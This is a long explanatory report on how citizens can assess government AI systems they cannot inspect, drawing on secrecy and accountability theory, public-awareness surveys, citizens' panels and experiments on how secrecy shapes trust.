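# How Citizens Can Judge Government AI Systems They Cannot Inspect

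## What makes a government AI system opaque, and what a citizen would need to know

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI), software that makes predictions or recommendations from patterns in data, to select benefit claims for fraud checks, screen travellers, sort grant applications and search drone footage. Citizens can examine very little of this software because agencies classify some of it, private vendors own much of the rest, and many systems have no useful published description. In this report, a system is opaque if outsiders cannot check whether it exists, how it works or what results it produces, whatever the reason.

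The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how opacity can affect one person. The tax authority in the Netherlands used a self-learning algorithm to help identify suspicious childcare benefit claims. The algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background, and officials wrongly accused many families of fraud. Families went bankrupt or broke up, and thousands of children went into foster care. When people challenged the system, officials said they could not access its inputs themselves, and some reportedly defended decisions "because the algorithm said so". A mother who asked why she had been accused could not find out which facts about her had raised suspicion, whether the method was any good, or who could correct it.

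The tax authority, meanwhile, knew a great deal about her. In *The Black Box Society*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale (2015) compared this sort of imbalance to a one-way mirror, which lets the people behind the glass watch everyone in front without being seen. He was thinking mainly of companies, but he listed the US airport security agency alongside banks and credit raters because it too turns personal data into risk scores and watch lists by methods that outsiders rarely get to scrutinise. If anything, the image suits a government better, because people can't switch to another tax authority as they sometimes can with a bank.

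### Three kinds of opacity

Pasquale's other image is the black box, a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe without knowing how one becomes the other. The Dutch mother saw only the output. In 2016, the information scholar Jenna Burrell identified three separate reasons a system can be opaque: deliberate secrecy, the observer's lack of technical skill, and a model too complex for anyone to follow.

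Deliberate secrecy, where someone has the information and withholds it, is the simplest of these. Pasquale divides it into physical or technical barriers such as passwords, legal duties not to tell, and obfuscation, as when a firm answers a request for information with 30 million pages of documents. In government, the secret may belong to someone else. The Knight Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem* cites a count of 157 uses of AI in US federal agencies, nearly half of which came from commercial vendors or from partnerships with them. A vendor that licenses a tool to an agency often keeps control of the source code, and an agency that doesn't have the code can't release it.

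Another obstacle is that most people lack the skill to read computer code, so they learn nothing directly from its publication. This matters less than it may seem to, because a journalist or an academic who understands the code can explain it to everyone else, provided the agency has released it.

A system can also be too complex for even experts to understand. In machine learning, engineers write a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers, sometimes billions of them, until the outputs fit the examples in the training data. The resulting decision rule is spread across all those numbers, and the engineers themselves may be unable to restate it as reasons a person could check. Publishing the system therefore helps little on its own, but someone with access can learn more by changing one input, keeping the others fixed, and seeing how the output changes.

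Keeping the three apart matters because officials can use one to hide another. Many government risk scores are short formulas that would fit on a page. An agency that declines to explain such a score by saying that AI is complicated is keeping the formula secret, and a disclosure order would fix that.

### AI inside classified agencies

Military and intelligence agencies combine secrecy with technical complexity, which the legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls a double black box. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she describes the outer box as national security decision-making, where much is classified, Congress is short of staff and expertise, and courts largely defer to the executive. This makes it hard for citizens to see what officials are doing. The inner box is the model, whose internal processes are too opaque for its users, and generally its programmers, to follow how it reached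 a recommendation. One of her examples is the software that the US Department of Defense runs over thousands of hours of drone footage to identify threatening activities and, ultimately, potential targets.

Deeks examines the consequences in her 2025 book, part of which appeared as the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*. A government lawyer who has to approve an operation would want to know whether the data behind the model was collected lawfully. If a contractor trained the model, the lawyer may have no practical way to find out whether collecting some of the data should have required a warrant. The senior officials who approve such tools may not be able to judge them either. The staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert body that Congress created, interviewed many officials who freely admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts. After a drone strike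 kills civilians, outsiders often cannot tell whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried it out. If a model was involved, they must also ask whether the commander, the engineers or the vendor was at fault. Deeks calls this combined problem "double unaccountability".

She contrasts the model with a human policymaker, whose thinking a lawyer can more easily probe. The contrast may overstate how easy humans are to probe, since they do not always know or give their real reasons. Somebody with access to a model can also run it on ten thousand test cases and count the errors, which is not possible with a human analyst. The inner box is therefore less of an obstacle than its name suggests, at least for people with access. The outer box keeps citizens from running the tests or learning whether anyone else has.

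A citizen can do more about government secrecy if she knows that something is being withheld. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) applies to governments a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele had drawn for private dealings. Suppose an agency is withholding photographs of detainee abuse. The photographs are a shallow secret if the public knows that they exist but not what they show, and a deep secret if the public has no idea that the agency holds any such evidence. People can request the photographs, sue for them, or make them an election issue only if they know that there is something to ask for.

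The legal scholar David Pozen measures the depth of a secret by how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they learn it. He uses the example of an imaginary CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leadership and a few people in the White House know, the secret is about as deep as a secret can be. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers also know, it is shallower, even though the public still suspects nothing, because the lawyers' main job is to enforce the law and they may well object. Similarly, a classified AI model that an independent inspector has tested is a shallower secret than one known only to the team that built it, although the two look identical from outside.

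Pozen also admits that the depth of a secret depends on how generally one describes it, a problem he cannot fully solve. It is no secret that US intelligence agencies use AI, but whether one of them runs a model that scores a particular group of travellers may still be a deep secret. A notice makes that secret shallower only if it is specific enough for somebody to start looking, so an official statement that "we use AI responsibly" does almost nothing.

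### Transparency without accountability

A government that publishes specific information becomes more transparent, because outsiders can get an accurate account of what it does. Accountability requires more. The political scientist Mark Bovens defined it in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament or an auditor.

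A government can be transparent without being accountable. In April 2026 the US federal government disclosed a list of 3,611 active or planned uses of AI. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that the descriptions were typically one sentence long, and that only one of the worrying uses it singles out came with even a proposal to involve the public. Another of those uses is a Palantir tool that an office of the health department uses to scan grant applications and flag those that conflict with the administration's policies. A charity can learn from the entry that the tool exists, but not whether the tool flagged its own application, and publishing the list doesn't oblige anyone to tell the charity. Bovens's definition of accountability requires a forum, questions and possible consequences, and the list provides none of them.

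Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford wrote in 2018 that "transparency alone cannot create accountable systems", a line the Knight Institute quotes. Seeing inside a system doesn't help people who have no power over those who run it.

Officials can also be accountable without being transparent to the public. A parliamentary committee that questions intelligence officials in private, and can cut their budget if it dislikes the answers, is holding them to account in Bovens's sense even though the public sees nothing. It is less clear how much this should reassure a citizen, since she has to trust the committee.

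### When secrecy is justified, and who may decide

Governments have good reasons for some secrecy. *Necessary but Illegitimate* (Mokrosinska, 2022) sets them out fairly, although its author is a critic. An enemy who learns where troops are can attack them. An intelligence source stops producing once the target knows about it. Police cannot infiltrate a criminal network if they announce where they will place undercover officers, and if a government announces a currency devaluation in advance, markets will move before it happens. Studies of the European Council of Ministers and the Swiss parliament also provide some evidence that officials argue more seriously and compromise more readily in private.

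Several of these reasons carry over to AI. Pasquale, who dislikes secrecy, accepts that terrorists should not be able to evade detection by knowing exactly what the security services are looking for. If a tax office published the score at which it opens a fraud inquiry, cheats could use it to stay just below the threshold. The data used to train a government model may well include the private records of people who have done nothing wrong.

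These reasons are much stronger in some cases than in others. Chinen (2009), in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, found that the argument from protecting intelligence sources and methods is often weaker than officials suppose. Some methods are already common knowledge, some are harder to evade than others, and protecting a source is worth only as much as the intelligence it provides. The same is largely true of fraud models. A claimant can change the figure she types into a form, but she can't change her date of birth, so disclosing that a model uses age would help cheats very little, though it could matter a lot to someone who suspects age discrimination.

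A strong reason for secrecy does not settle who gets to invoke it. The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska makes this point in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026). She argues that if necessity alone could justify secrecy, each new threat would be a reason to lower the standard, until no standard remained. She cites the British government's refusal to release the Cabinet minutes on military action in Iraq. Ministers used a veto meant for exceptional cases, and the Information Commissioner, who oversees the country's freedom of information law, observed that disclosures of this kind would "by definition, always" count as exceptional.

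In 1999, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the underlying dilemma. Some policies that a democracy may legitimately want will fail, or work much less well, if the government publishes them. Yet democratic policies need the consent of citizens, and citizens cannot consent to what they do not know about.

Thompson's solution is for citizens to debate the rules under which officials keep secrets, since they cannot debate the secrets themselves. Pozen divides this process into three stages. At Time One, the public openly decides how much transparency to give up, and of what kind. At Time Two, officials act in secret within those limits. At Time Three, perhaps years later, the public finds out what they did and judges it. Thompson and his co-author Amy Gutmann turned this idea into a test: the government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that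 it is hiding the details. A legislature could apply this test to a fraud model fairly easily by debating in public whether the tax office may score claims at all, what data it may use and how often it must report its errors, while leaving the exact threshold secret.

That would be an improvement on much past practice. Thompson (2004) remarked in *Democratic Secrecy* that until recently even the US government's criteria for classifying information had been secret. His solution also does not work for deep secrets. As Pozen argues, the public cannot meaningfully agree at Time One to things it will never know about, and Time Three may never come.

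Rahul Sagar's 2007 paper *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* raises a more fundamental objection. Explaining why something must stay secret can itself reveal the secret, so the executive, which citizens want to check, has to judge how much explanation is safe. This is like "asking the suspect to provide the evidence". Officials can refuse to give reasons, or give reasons too general to dispute. Sagar's example was the total budget of the US intelligence agencies, which the government had refused to reveal for decades. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, had told Congress that publishing a single figure would soon lead to a detailed description of the agencies' activities.

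The example no longer supports the objection well. Congress passed a law in 2007 that requires the government to publish the total each year, and the agencies have done so while keeping most of the breakdown secret. Congress, a body outside the executive, made its own judgment of the harm disclosure would do and overruled the executive. Sagar's worry still applies where no outside body has the access or the will to do that. For a particular agency's AI tools, it is often hard to know whether such a body exists.

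### The five questions

If the Gutmann and Thompson test is roughly right, a citizen can judge whether her government should be running a system without seeing its code or its thresholds. What she needs is an answer to each of five questions:

1. Does the system exist?
2. What is it for, and under what law does it run?
3. How well does it work?
4. Whom does it harm?
5. Who answers for it?

Citizens first need to know that a system exists, because they cannot ask about one whose existence is hidden. They also need to know what the system does and which statute permits it, because a court or legislature needs both facts to assess whether the agency has exceeded its powers.

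People can easily misjudge how well a system works from a single number. Suppose a benefits office has 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claimants, which is its false positive rate. The model therefore flags 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones. About 85% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong, even though both rates sound respectable.

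Citizens need to ask about harm separately because an average can hide it. An overall false positive rate of 5% can mean 4% for nine-tenths of honest claimants and 14% for the remaining tenth. If that tenth consists mostly of immigrants, the office has a problem like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and the overall rate does not show it.

The last question is which person or office must explain the system's errors to somebody with the power to act on them. An official who says "the algorithm said so" has not answered it. A government can answer any one of the five questions without answering the others. For example, an official list may show that a tool exists but not give its error rate, and outside testers may find a serious bias in a tool that no official admits to being in charge of.

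## What surveys and citizens' panels show about public awareness

Almost everyone in Britain has heard of AI, but few people have heard that it might help decide who receives welfare benefits. The clearest evidence comes from *How do people feel about AI?*, a survey that two British research institutes, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, ran with public funding from UK Research and Innovation. Between 25 October and 24 November 2024, 3,513 UK adults read a definition of AI and then said whether they had heard of each of eight uses. While 90% had heard of facial recognition in policing, only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits such as Universal Credit, the lowest figure for any of the eight.

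Awareness seems to depend more on news coverage than on how likely a system is to affect someone. In Britain, 93% of people had heard of driverless cars, which were not yet part of everyday life, but only 24% had heard of software that predicts whether a person will repay a loan. The institute got similar results for loan and benefit tools in 2022/23, so these tools have not become much better known as more organisations adopt them.

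The sample is strong. NatCen, which did the fieldwork, reports in *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* that 62% of the people it invited took part and that it had originally recruited them at random. The survey's weakness is that respondents assessed their own awareness. Because all eight uses were real technologies, the survey can't show how many people said yes because something sounded familiar. Researchers can check for this by adding an invented item to the list. This survey didn't include one, so the true figure for welfare may well be lower than 18%.

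The researchers also asked about personal experience only for chatbots, and not for the rest of the eight uses, because they thought people would find it difficult to say whether they had any. This was sensible, and it shows how little a survey can reveal about opaque systems, since a claimant can't report that a model scored her claim if nobody told her.

Surveys find much higher awareness when they ask about AI in general. DSIT (2026), the UK's science and technology department, found that 97% of people were at least aware of AI. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2025) found that the share who had heard nothing about it fell from 15% in December 2022 to 5% in June 2025, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* put it at 4% in early 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about nine in ten adults had heard of chatbots. *Trustworthy artificial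 intelligence in the public sector* (2026), from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, draws on the widest survey. It covered 38 countries, though two of them did not ask the questions about AI.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | What people were asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Oct–Nov 2024 | 3,513 UK adults | Whether they had heard of each of eight uses | 90% police facial recognition, 18% welfare eligibility |
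| Pew Research Center | June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | "How much have you heard or read about AI?" | 47% a lot, 48% a little, 5% nothing |
| OECD | Mostly Sept–Nov 2025 | National samples in 36 countries | How familiar they were with the term "artificial intelligence" | 40% could explain it, 50% had a general idea, 8% unfamiliar |
| DSIT | Nov 2025–Mar 2026 | 30,698 UK residents aged 16 and over | How much they knew about AI of any form | 97% at least aware |
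| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb–Mar 2026 | 1,330 US adults | How much they had heard, read or seen about AI | 45% a great deal or a lot, 4% nothing |

The general questions are about AI itself, not how governments use it. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may know nothing about the model in her local benefits office. Self-reported knowledge of AI also falls steeply with age, which the overall figures don't show. DSIT found that 84% of people aged 16 to 19 said they knew a lot or a fair amount about AI, compared with 9% of those aged 85 or over.

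The nearest US equivalent to the British question about particular uses is in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF. On 25 February 2026, ITIF polled 1,976 adults online about a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, over limits on the military's use of AI. Only 12% had heard a lot about the dispute, and 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all". Awareness of the military's less publicised uses of AI is probably even lower.

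### Hearing of a system and being able to judge it

Someone who has heard that the police use facial recognition can answer at most the first of the five questions. She knows the details if she can also say whether her own police force scans faces in the street or only compares suspects' photographs with its files, and under what law. To judge the system, she needs to know how often it makes mistakes, whom they affect, and who has to correct them. These surveys measured people's opinions and whether they had heard of such systems, but did not test anyone on the details of a government system.

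People readily give opinions that depend on those details. In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 66% expected facial recognition to be more accurate than police officers at identifying wanted criminals and missing people, while 54% worried about false accusations. Whether the expectation or the worry is justified depends on error rates, and a person could read about facial recognition for years without learning them.

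People's answers about welfare were based on even less knowledge of any real system. In the same survey, 59% were concerned about AI that assesses welfare eligibility, but only 18% had heard of it, so at least 41% were worried about something they had not heard of before the interview. A person can reasonably dislike the idea of software deciding whether she can pay her rent. But this concern is a reaction to a short description, and we can learn very little from it about the welfare scoring systems that governments actually run.

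Concern about this use had risen from 44% in 2022/23, while awareness had barely changed. The two surveys used different samples, so the size of the rise is uncertain. If the rise is real, growing unease about AI in general seems a more likely cause than anything people had learned about benefits offices.

The OECD asked more directly about government, but it asked about the future. Respondents rated, from 0 to 10, how confident they were that each of six outcomes would be achieved. On average, 43% were confident that AI would bring services better suited to individual needs, and 34% that agencies would be transparent about how and where they use it. The OECD labels the 35% who were confident of none of the six outcomes "very skeptical".

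That label is too strong, because only scores of 6 or more counted as confidence. Someone who gave all six outcomes a 5, the midpoint, was put in the same group as someone who gave them all a 0. For any single outcome, up to a quarter of people chose the midpoint or "don't know". The OECD warns against treating the answers as fully informed, stable attitudes, because many people's answers about "AI" may reflect what they have picked up from the media or their general trust in government. Some respondents may have first learned that governments use AI from the introduction to the question.

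The OECD also found that people who said they could explain AI to others were more optimistic about its use in government. About three in ten of them were confident of at least five of the six outcomes, compared with one in ten of those who did not know the term. The survey measured how familiar people said they were with AI, not what they knew about government systems, so it can't show that scepticism comes from ignorance or that information would reduce it. People who like AI may also be more inclined to learn about it.

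Small changes in wording can greatly alter the meaning of a survey result, and press reports often lose them. In late 2025 the polling company Opinium surveyed more than 2,000 UK adults for Nesta, a British innovation charity. Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reported that 41% believed AI was dangerous and should not be used in the public sector. Kathy Peach, who directs the Nesta centre behind the survey, attached the same 41% to the view that it was "dangerous or unproven" in *Giving the public a seat at the table on AI decision*. Her version deserves some weight because of her role, and it is much milder, since plenty of people who think a tool is unproven would be happy for the government to test it.

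### National security and the limits of asking

Researchers have paid less attention to what people know about AI in national security. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviewed studies of public attitudes and found that only about 11.5% focused on security. The most useful British study is *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (Powell, Oswald and Janjeva, 2025), from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). It combined a survey with a citizens' panel of 33 people. Savanta's *Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security* (2025) describes the fieldwork, which the institute commissioned. It consisted of online interviews with 3,035 UK adults between 31 October and 25 November 2024, plus an extra sample of 519 people aged 18 to 24. Interviewing only online leaves out the roughly 5% of adults who don't use the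 internet.

Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* reported that 61% of respondents said they understood the agencies' work "slightly" or "not at all", while 7% said "a lot". Carter's *79% Support Personal Data Being Processed to Investigate Crime* added that only 15% were completely aware that the agencies can collect information about people in the UK without their knowledge, although Parliament debated this power and wrote it into published law.

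The same people mostly supported the agencies. Carter reported that 79% favoured collecting and processing personal data to investigate terrorism and serious crime, and 75% favoured it to detect foreign spies. Support fell to 52% for shaping the agencies' long-term strategies and to 28% for sharing the data with companies. It was also lower among young adults and vulnerable adults.

Powell and colleagues found that the public did not regard automated processing as inherently less intrusive than human processing, and that people cared about accuracy and fairness as much as about intrusion. An agency therefore can't assume that people will accept wider collection of messages just because software reads them and no analyst ever sees them.

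The question behind the 79% names a purpose that nearly everyone shares, so the figure doesn't show approval of any particular system. A person can want the police to catch terrorists without having any view on how well the software works. A poll commissioned by Demand Progress (2026), a US campaign group, stressed the means instead. It first mentioned location tracking, web browsing and phone records, then asked whether the government should be able to compel AI companies to give it "unrestricted access" to technology for analysing citizens' personal data. In response, 66% disagreed and 29% agreed. The sponsor had a cause to promote, so the poll is poor evidence of what Americans think. It is better evidence that support depends on whether the question describes the purpose or the means, although the two surveys covered different countries.

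People do agree that somebody should check these systems. CENTRIC's *Citizen Consultation on the Police Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which involved more than 10,000 people across the UK, reported a need for independent oversight of every deployment. Powell and colleagues also found that oversight was a top priority, but that the public understood very little about the oversight that already exists.

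These surveys and panels cover only powers and technologies that researchers can name. No survey can measure awareness of a deep secret, because researchers cannot ask about a programme they do not know exists. If they did know, asking 3,000 people about it would disclose it.

A random survey is unlikely to reach insiders. If 200 of the UK's roughly 68 million people knew about a classified model, a random sample of 3,500 would have about a 1% chance of including even one of them, and secrecy law would probably stop that person from saying so. Researchers could instead ask whether people think the agencies use AI that the public doesn't know about, but the answers would measure suspicion and would not distinguish correct guesses from wrong ones.

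### Citizens' panels and juries

Surveys mostly record what people think before anyone has explained the subject to them, while citizens' panels and juries try to find out what people would think afterwards. Organisers choose a group of ordinary people by lot or to match the population, give them information and access to experts, let them discuss the subject for some hours or days, and ask for recommendations. In 2024, for example, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union, the Belgian government convened 60 randomly selected citizens to discuss the future of AI in the EU.

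The most relevant British example is Nesta's "Public AI Task Force", in which 281 people judged two tools that public bodies already had or were testing. The first was Consult, which the government's AI unit built to analyse responses to public consultations. In May and June 2025, 144 people met in 18 workshops, half of them online and the rest in Manchester, Newcastle and London. According to Nesta, staff assessed the tool against a standard set of criteria and experts reviewed the teaching material. Participants then learned about AI and its risks and benefits, followed by Consult and the service it would support. They discussed the tool in groups and voted on whether the government should use it and on what conditions.

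By the end, 60% felt positive about Consult, according to the summary in the Civic Tech Field Guide. The other 137 people examined Magic Notes, which transcribes and summarises social workers' meetings, and 74% of them thought its benefits outweighed its risks. Nesta also found that taking part increased people's trust in public-sector AI, and that both developers accepted every recommendation.

These results are encouraging, but they are limited evidence about the effect of information. Nesta's national survey had found that only 40% of adults trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. The gap between that figure and the 74% can't be credited to the workshops, because one question was about the whole public sector and the other about a single note-taking tool. Only 13% of the Magic Notes participants were satisfied with the existing social care process, so almost any improvement may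 have looked attractive. People may also come to trust an institution because it listened to them, regardless of what they learned about its software. Randomised experiments are better at separating these effects.

It also matters who funds and advises a project. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded this one, and Nesta lists people from the government's AI unit and from Beam, the company that makes Magic Notes, among its advisers. Their interests differ, which is somewhat reassuring. An earlier British project had a more awkward sponsor, the AI company DeepMind. *Democratising decisions about technology* came out of DeepMind's partnership with the RSA, a British charity, and its case studies included criminal justice. DeepMind's involvement doesn't make the conclusions wrong, but a company that develops AI has an interest in which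 questions a jury considers.

Universities organise many of the other panels. In September 2024, ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, and the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public ran dialogues in Liverpool and Cambridge on policing, health and other subjects. They brought together 40 members of the public and academic experts, according to ai@cam's *AI Public Dialogues*. In November 2025, the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Geneva held an assembly in which 40 citizens produced 20 proposals, described in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The organisers also surveyed 734 residents, which was useful because 40 people can't represent a whole population.

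A citizens' panel is too small to measure public support precisely. If 20 members of a 33-person panel support something, that is 61%. Even if the panel were a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 17 percentage points, so support in the whole population could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 77%. For a survey of 3,035 people, the margin is about 2 points. Panels are also less representative than a random sample, because people who agree to spend a weekend discussing data processing are not typical of the population.

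Panels are much better than surveys at bringing out people's reasons, and questions that the organisers had not thought to ask. Nesta recorded that some of the people who examined Magic Notes wanted to know why the consultation had not happened before more than 100 councils piloted the tool. *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that an Irish citizens' jury on AI in healthcare called for an independent commissioner who would make the public more aware of how AI is used in healthcare and run a complaints process. Those two duties are close to the first and last of the five questions. A panel of a few dozen people can show that such a demand exists and is reasonable, but not how common it is.

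A panel's judgement also depends on what its members see. When ai@cam asked 95 people from Cambridgeshire about AI in local government, it showed them explanatory videos and five fictionalised case studies. Their answers can help a council decide what kinds of system to consider, but they are not judgements of any system that a council runs.

This is a bigger problem in national security. Many participants in the CETaS study assumed that the intelligence agencies had minimal oversight, and many were surprised and reassured to learn what the agencies must do before collecting data, as Carter reported. Powell and colleagues conclude that telling the public about the existing safeguards would probably increase trust significantly. They may be right, but the participants learned what the rules require and could not check whether the agencies follow them when using a particular AI tool. Panel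 members would need security clearance to check that, and could then tell the public very little about what they found.

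## Experiments on how people judge what is hidden from them

People form opinions about secret information even when they cannot check it, and they base those opinions partly on the secrecy itself. Someone who learns that a report is classified might conclude that it contains good information, or that the government has something to hide. Researchers have found evidence of both reactions in randomised experiments. In the simplest kind, two randomly chosen groups read the same text except for one detail, such as a "secret" stamp. If their average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the stamp is the likely cause.

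### The secrecy heuristic

Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) proposed in *The Secrecy Heuristic* that people treat secrecy as a sign of quality. A heuristic is a rule of thumb people use for hard questions, and almost anyone would find it hard to judge the quality of foreign policy information.

The press article *how secrecy can distort data* (2013) describes the researchers' first two experiments. In the first, 97 Americans recruited online played the part of a State Department adviser. They read one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each of four foreign politicians, then rated from 1 to 5 whether the United States should support each one's campaign. Some learned that the unfavourable facts were classified and the favourable ones public, while others learned the reverse. The average rating was 2.53 when the unfavourable facts were classified and 3.01 when the favourable ones were,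 so people gave more weight to the classified facts.

In the second experiment, 56 students each read two real government papers from 1995 about whether to stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department's paper supported intervention and the National Security Council's opposed it, according to *Want your report to be read and believed?* (Roggeveen, 2013). For each student, one of the two papers had a stamp showing that it had once been secret. Students rated the quality of the Council's paper 8 out of 11 with the stamp and 6.89 without it. Across both papers the gap was smaller, 7.46 against 6.93, but *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reports that it was statistically significant.

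If about half the students saw each version, these figures imply that the State Department's paper scored about 6.9 with the stamp and 7.0 without it, so the whole effect would have come from the other paper. Schneier's *Secret Information Is More Trusted* quotes a newspaper article in which Travers and his co-authors summarized the result more strongly, saying that most people thought whichever document had been classified was more accurate and better reasoned. The difference between the papers may be due to chance, since there were only 56 students, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on this experiment alone.

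The third experiment used a single National Security Council document, and people again rated it higher when they believed it was secret. They also judged other people's decisions more favourably when those decisions relied on secret information. Richey reports a correlation of 0.41 between the ratings of the information and the ratings of the decision. This is the most important result for understanding opaque systems, because it suggests that officials can get credit for a decision because the evidence behind it is labelled secret.

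It is less clear whether any of this is a mistake. The three psychologists wrote in The New York Times piece *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* that people "tend to inflate the value" of secret information simply because it is secret. Dick Heuer, in a comment on Richey's post, objected that classified reports might be more accurate than newspaper reports, and nobody had shown otherwise. Another commenter replied that the participants had read the same information under both labels.

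That reply does not answer Heuer's objection. Readers can learn something from a label that is not in the text, for example that a claim may have come from an intercepted phone call rather than a rumour. Students who knew nothing about Belarusian arms sales had little else to judge by. Travers and his colleagues themselves accept that secret information is sometimes better, and suggest this as one source of the heuristic, along with people's experience of gossip and the effort governments put into keeping secrets.

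The heuristic works only as long as agencies classify things because they are valuable. An agency can also classify a vendor's sales presentation, or an evaluation that went badly. If a minister announces that classified tests have shown a fraud model to be accurate, the heuristic would lead people to give the tests extra credit, although no outsider can check them. The experiments did not test this situation. Their participants read the secret material, and none of it concerned AI.

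### Approval of secret policies

People are less generous when they judge a government for keeping a policy secret. The best evidence comes from *Why So Secretive?* (Myrick, 2020), which reports three survey experiments from November 2018, each with about 1,000 US adults.

Participants each read about two imaginary crises abroad, one involving a dictator who tortured his people and the other a civil war that threatened to spread. The US government intervened in both. In one it informed the public, and in the other it kept the operation "completely secret from the American public". Participants rated their approval of each operation from 1 to 7. They then learned whether it had succeeded or failed a year later, which was assigned at random, and rated their approval again.

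The second and third experiments also varied other details. The second told some people that more than 80% of the public opposed interfering in the country. In the third, military experts had agreed that secrecy would not affect the outcome, but the government kept the secret anyway. The table shows how much secrecy and success changed approval on the seven-point scale.

| Myrick's experiment | Secrecy, before people knew the outcome | Secrecy, after they knew it | Success instead of failure |
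|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Secret operation | −0.59 | −0.18 | +1.20 |
| 2. Some told of public opposition | −0.58 | −0.27 | +1.21 |
| 3. Secrecy gave no advantage | −0.89 | −0.50 | +1.19 |

Myrick concludes that Americans have only a weak preference for transparency and care much more about results. In the first experiment, her estimates imply an approval of about 4.1 for secretly sending money and weapons to rebels who then won, and about 3.1 for doing the same openly and failing. To check whether asking twice had drawn attention to the outcome, she repeated the experiment on another 1,000 people and asked only once, at the end. The effect of secrecy was even smaller.

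Myrick is probably right about foreign interventions whose results eventually become public. Opaque systems differ because secrecy tends to hide their results too. Myrick simply told her participants that the operation had worked. A citizen who knows that her tax office uses a secret risk model isn't told whether it works, so she is closer to the participants before they knew the outcome. At that stage, secrecy lowered their rating of the government by between 0.6 and 0.9 points.

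The reason for the secrecy also matters. Myrick (2023), in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, gave US adults different justifications for negotiating an agreement in secret. People generally disliked secrecy, but they found it more acceptable when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made an agreement more likely, and less acceptable when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home.

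This seems to conflict with her earlier work, in which secrecy did no detectable extra damage when most of the public opposed the operation. The results probably differ because the earlier scenario never gave a motive for the secrecy. Participants knew that the public opposed the operation and that the government had kept it secret, but they had to connect the two facts themselves. In the later experiment, the government gave the criticism as its reason. An agency that hides an AI tool will rarely admit to such a reason, so people may be more tolerant of real secrecy than they would be if they knew the reason for it.

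*Estimating the causal effect of transparency on policy evaluations* reports a clearer effect of secrecy in a German experiment on international agreements. An agreement negotiated without transparency was almost 16% less likely to win approval than an otherwise identical one negotiated openly. So secrecy can still noticeably reduce approval even when people know what they are getting.

### How people can trust a secret and resent it

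These results are compatible because rating a document is a different task from approving a policy. The students who read about the fighter jets had the whole text, and the stamp was only a clue to its source. Myrick's participants were judging a government that had withheld information from people like them. Someone who reads a leaked memo on a benefits model might trust the reported error rate more because the memo was secret, and also be angrier that the office never published it.

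People's judgments also depend on what they can see of a secret. Nyhan (2021) reports two experiments, each with about 2,500 Americans, that Dartmouth (2016) had announced earlier. They concerned TWA Flight 800, which exploded in 1996 when fuel vapour ignited, although conspiracy theorists blame a US Navy missile. Some participants read three documents that supported the official explanation. Others read the same documents with areas blacked out so that they looked redacted, and a control group read none.

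The documents without redactions consistently reduced belief in conspiracy theories compared with the control group. The redacted ones reduced it less, or not at all. The redactions mostly cancelled the benefit of the documents, about equally among people who were prone to conspiracy theories and people who weren't. Dartmouth's headline that redacted documents "may fuel" such beliefs is therefore too strong if it suggests that people would have been better off reading nothing.

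A stamp on a complete document therefore seems to raise its value, while visible gaps lower it. If an agency releases a partly blacked-out assessment of an AI system, readers may discount the sound parts because of the gaps, even if these hide only employees' phone numbers. Their suspicion would be reasonable if the agency had a record of using redactions to hide its failures, but readers can't tell from the documents alone whether it has one.

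Governments can also benefit from revealing part of a secret. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) calls this "quasi-secrecy" and gives the example of unnamed officials who describe a policy to the press. Its author argues from two survey experiments that such statements can increase support for military force because people infer that the policy is succeeding. Outcomes mattered far more than secrecy in Myrick's experiments, so an official who can persuade people that a secret programme works has little need to defend the secrecy. An unnamed official could easily tell reporters that an AI tool has stopped several attacks, and the claim would be almost impossible to check.

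### Explaining an algorithm and describing its risks

Most of the experiments on algorithms test whether more information makes people trust a system more. In 2023, the public administration scholar Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen separated two forms of transparency that agencies often treat as one. An algorithm is accessible if outsiders can examine it, and explainable if the agency can tell a person why the algorithm reached its decision. His participants read about either a refused visa application or a suspected case of welfare fraud.

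Explanations increased trust more than access did, both in the algorithm and in the human official. The effects also differed between the visa and welfare scenarios, so explanations may not bring the same benefit in every office.

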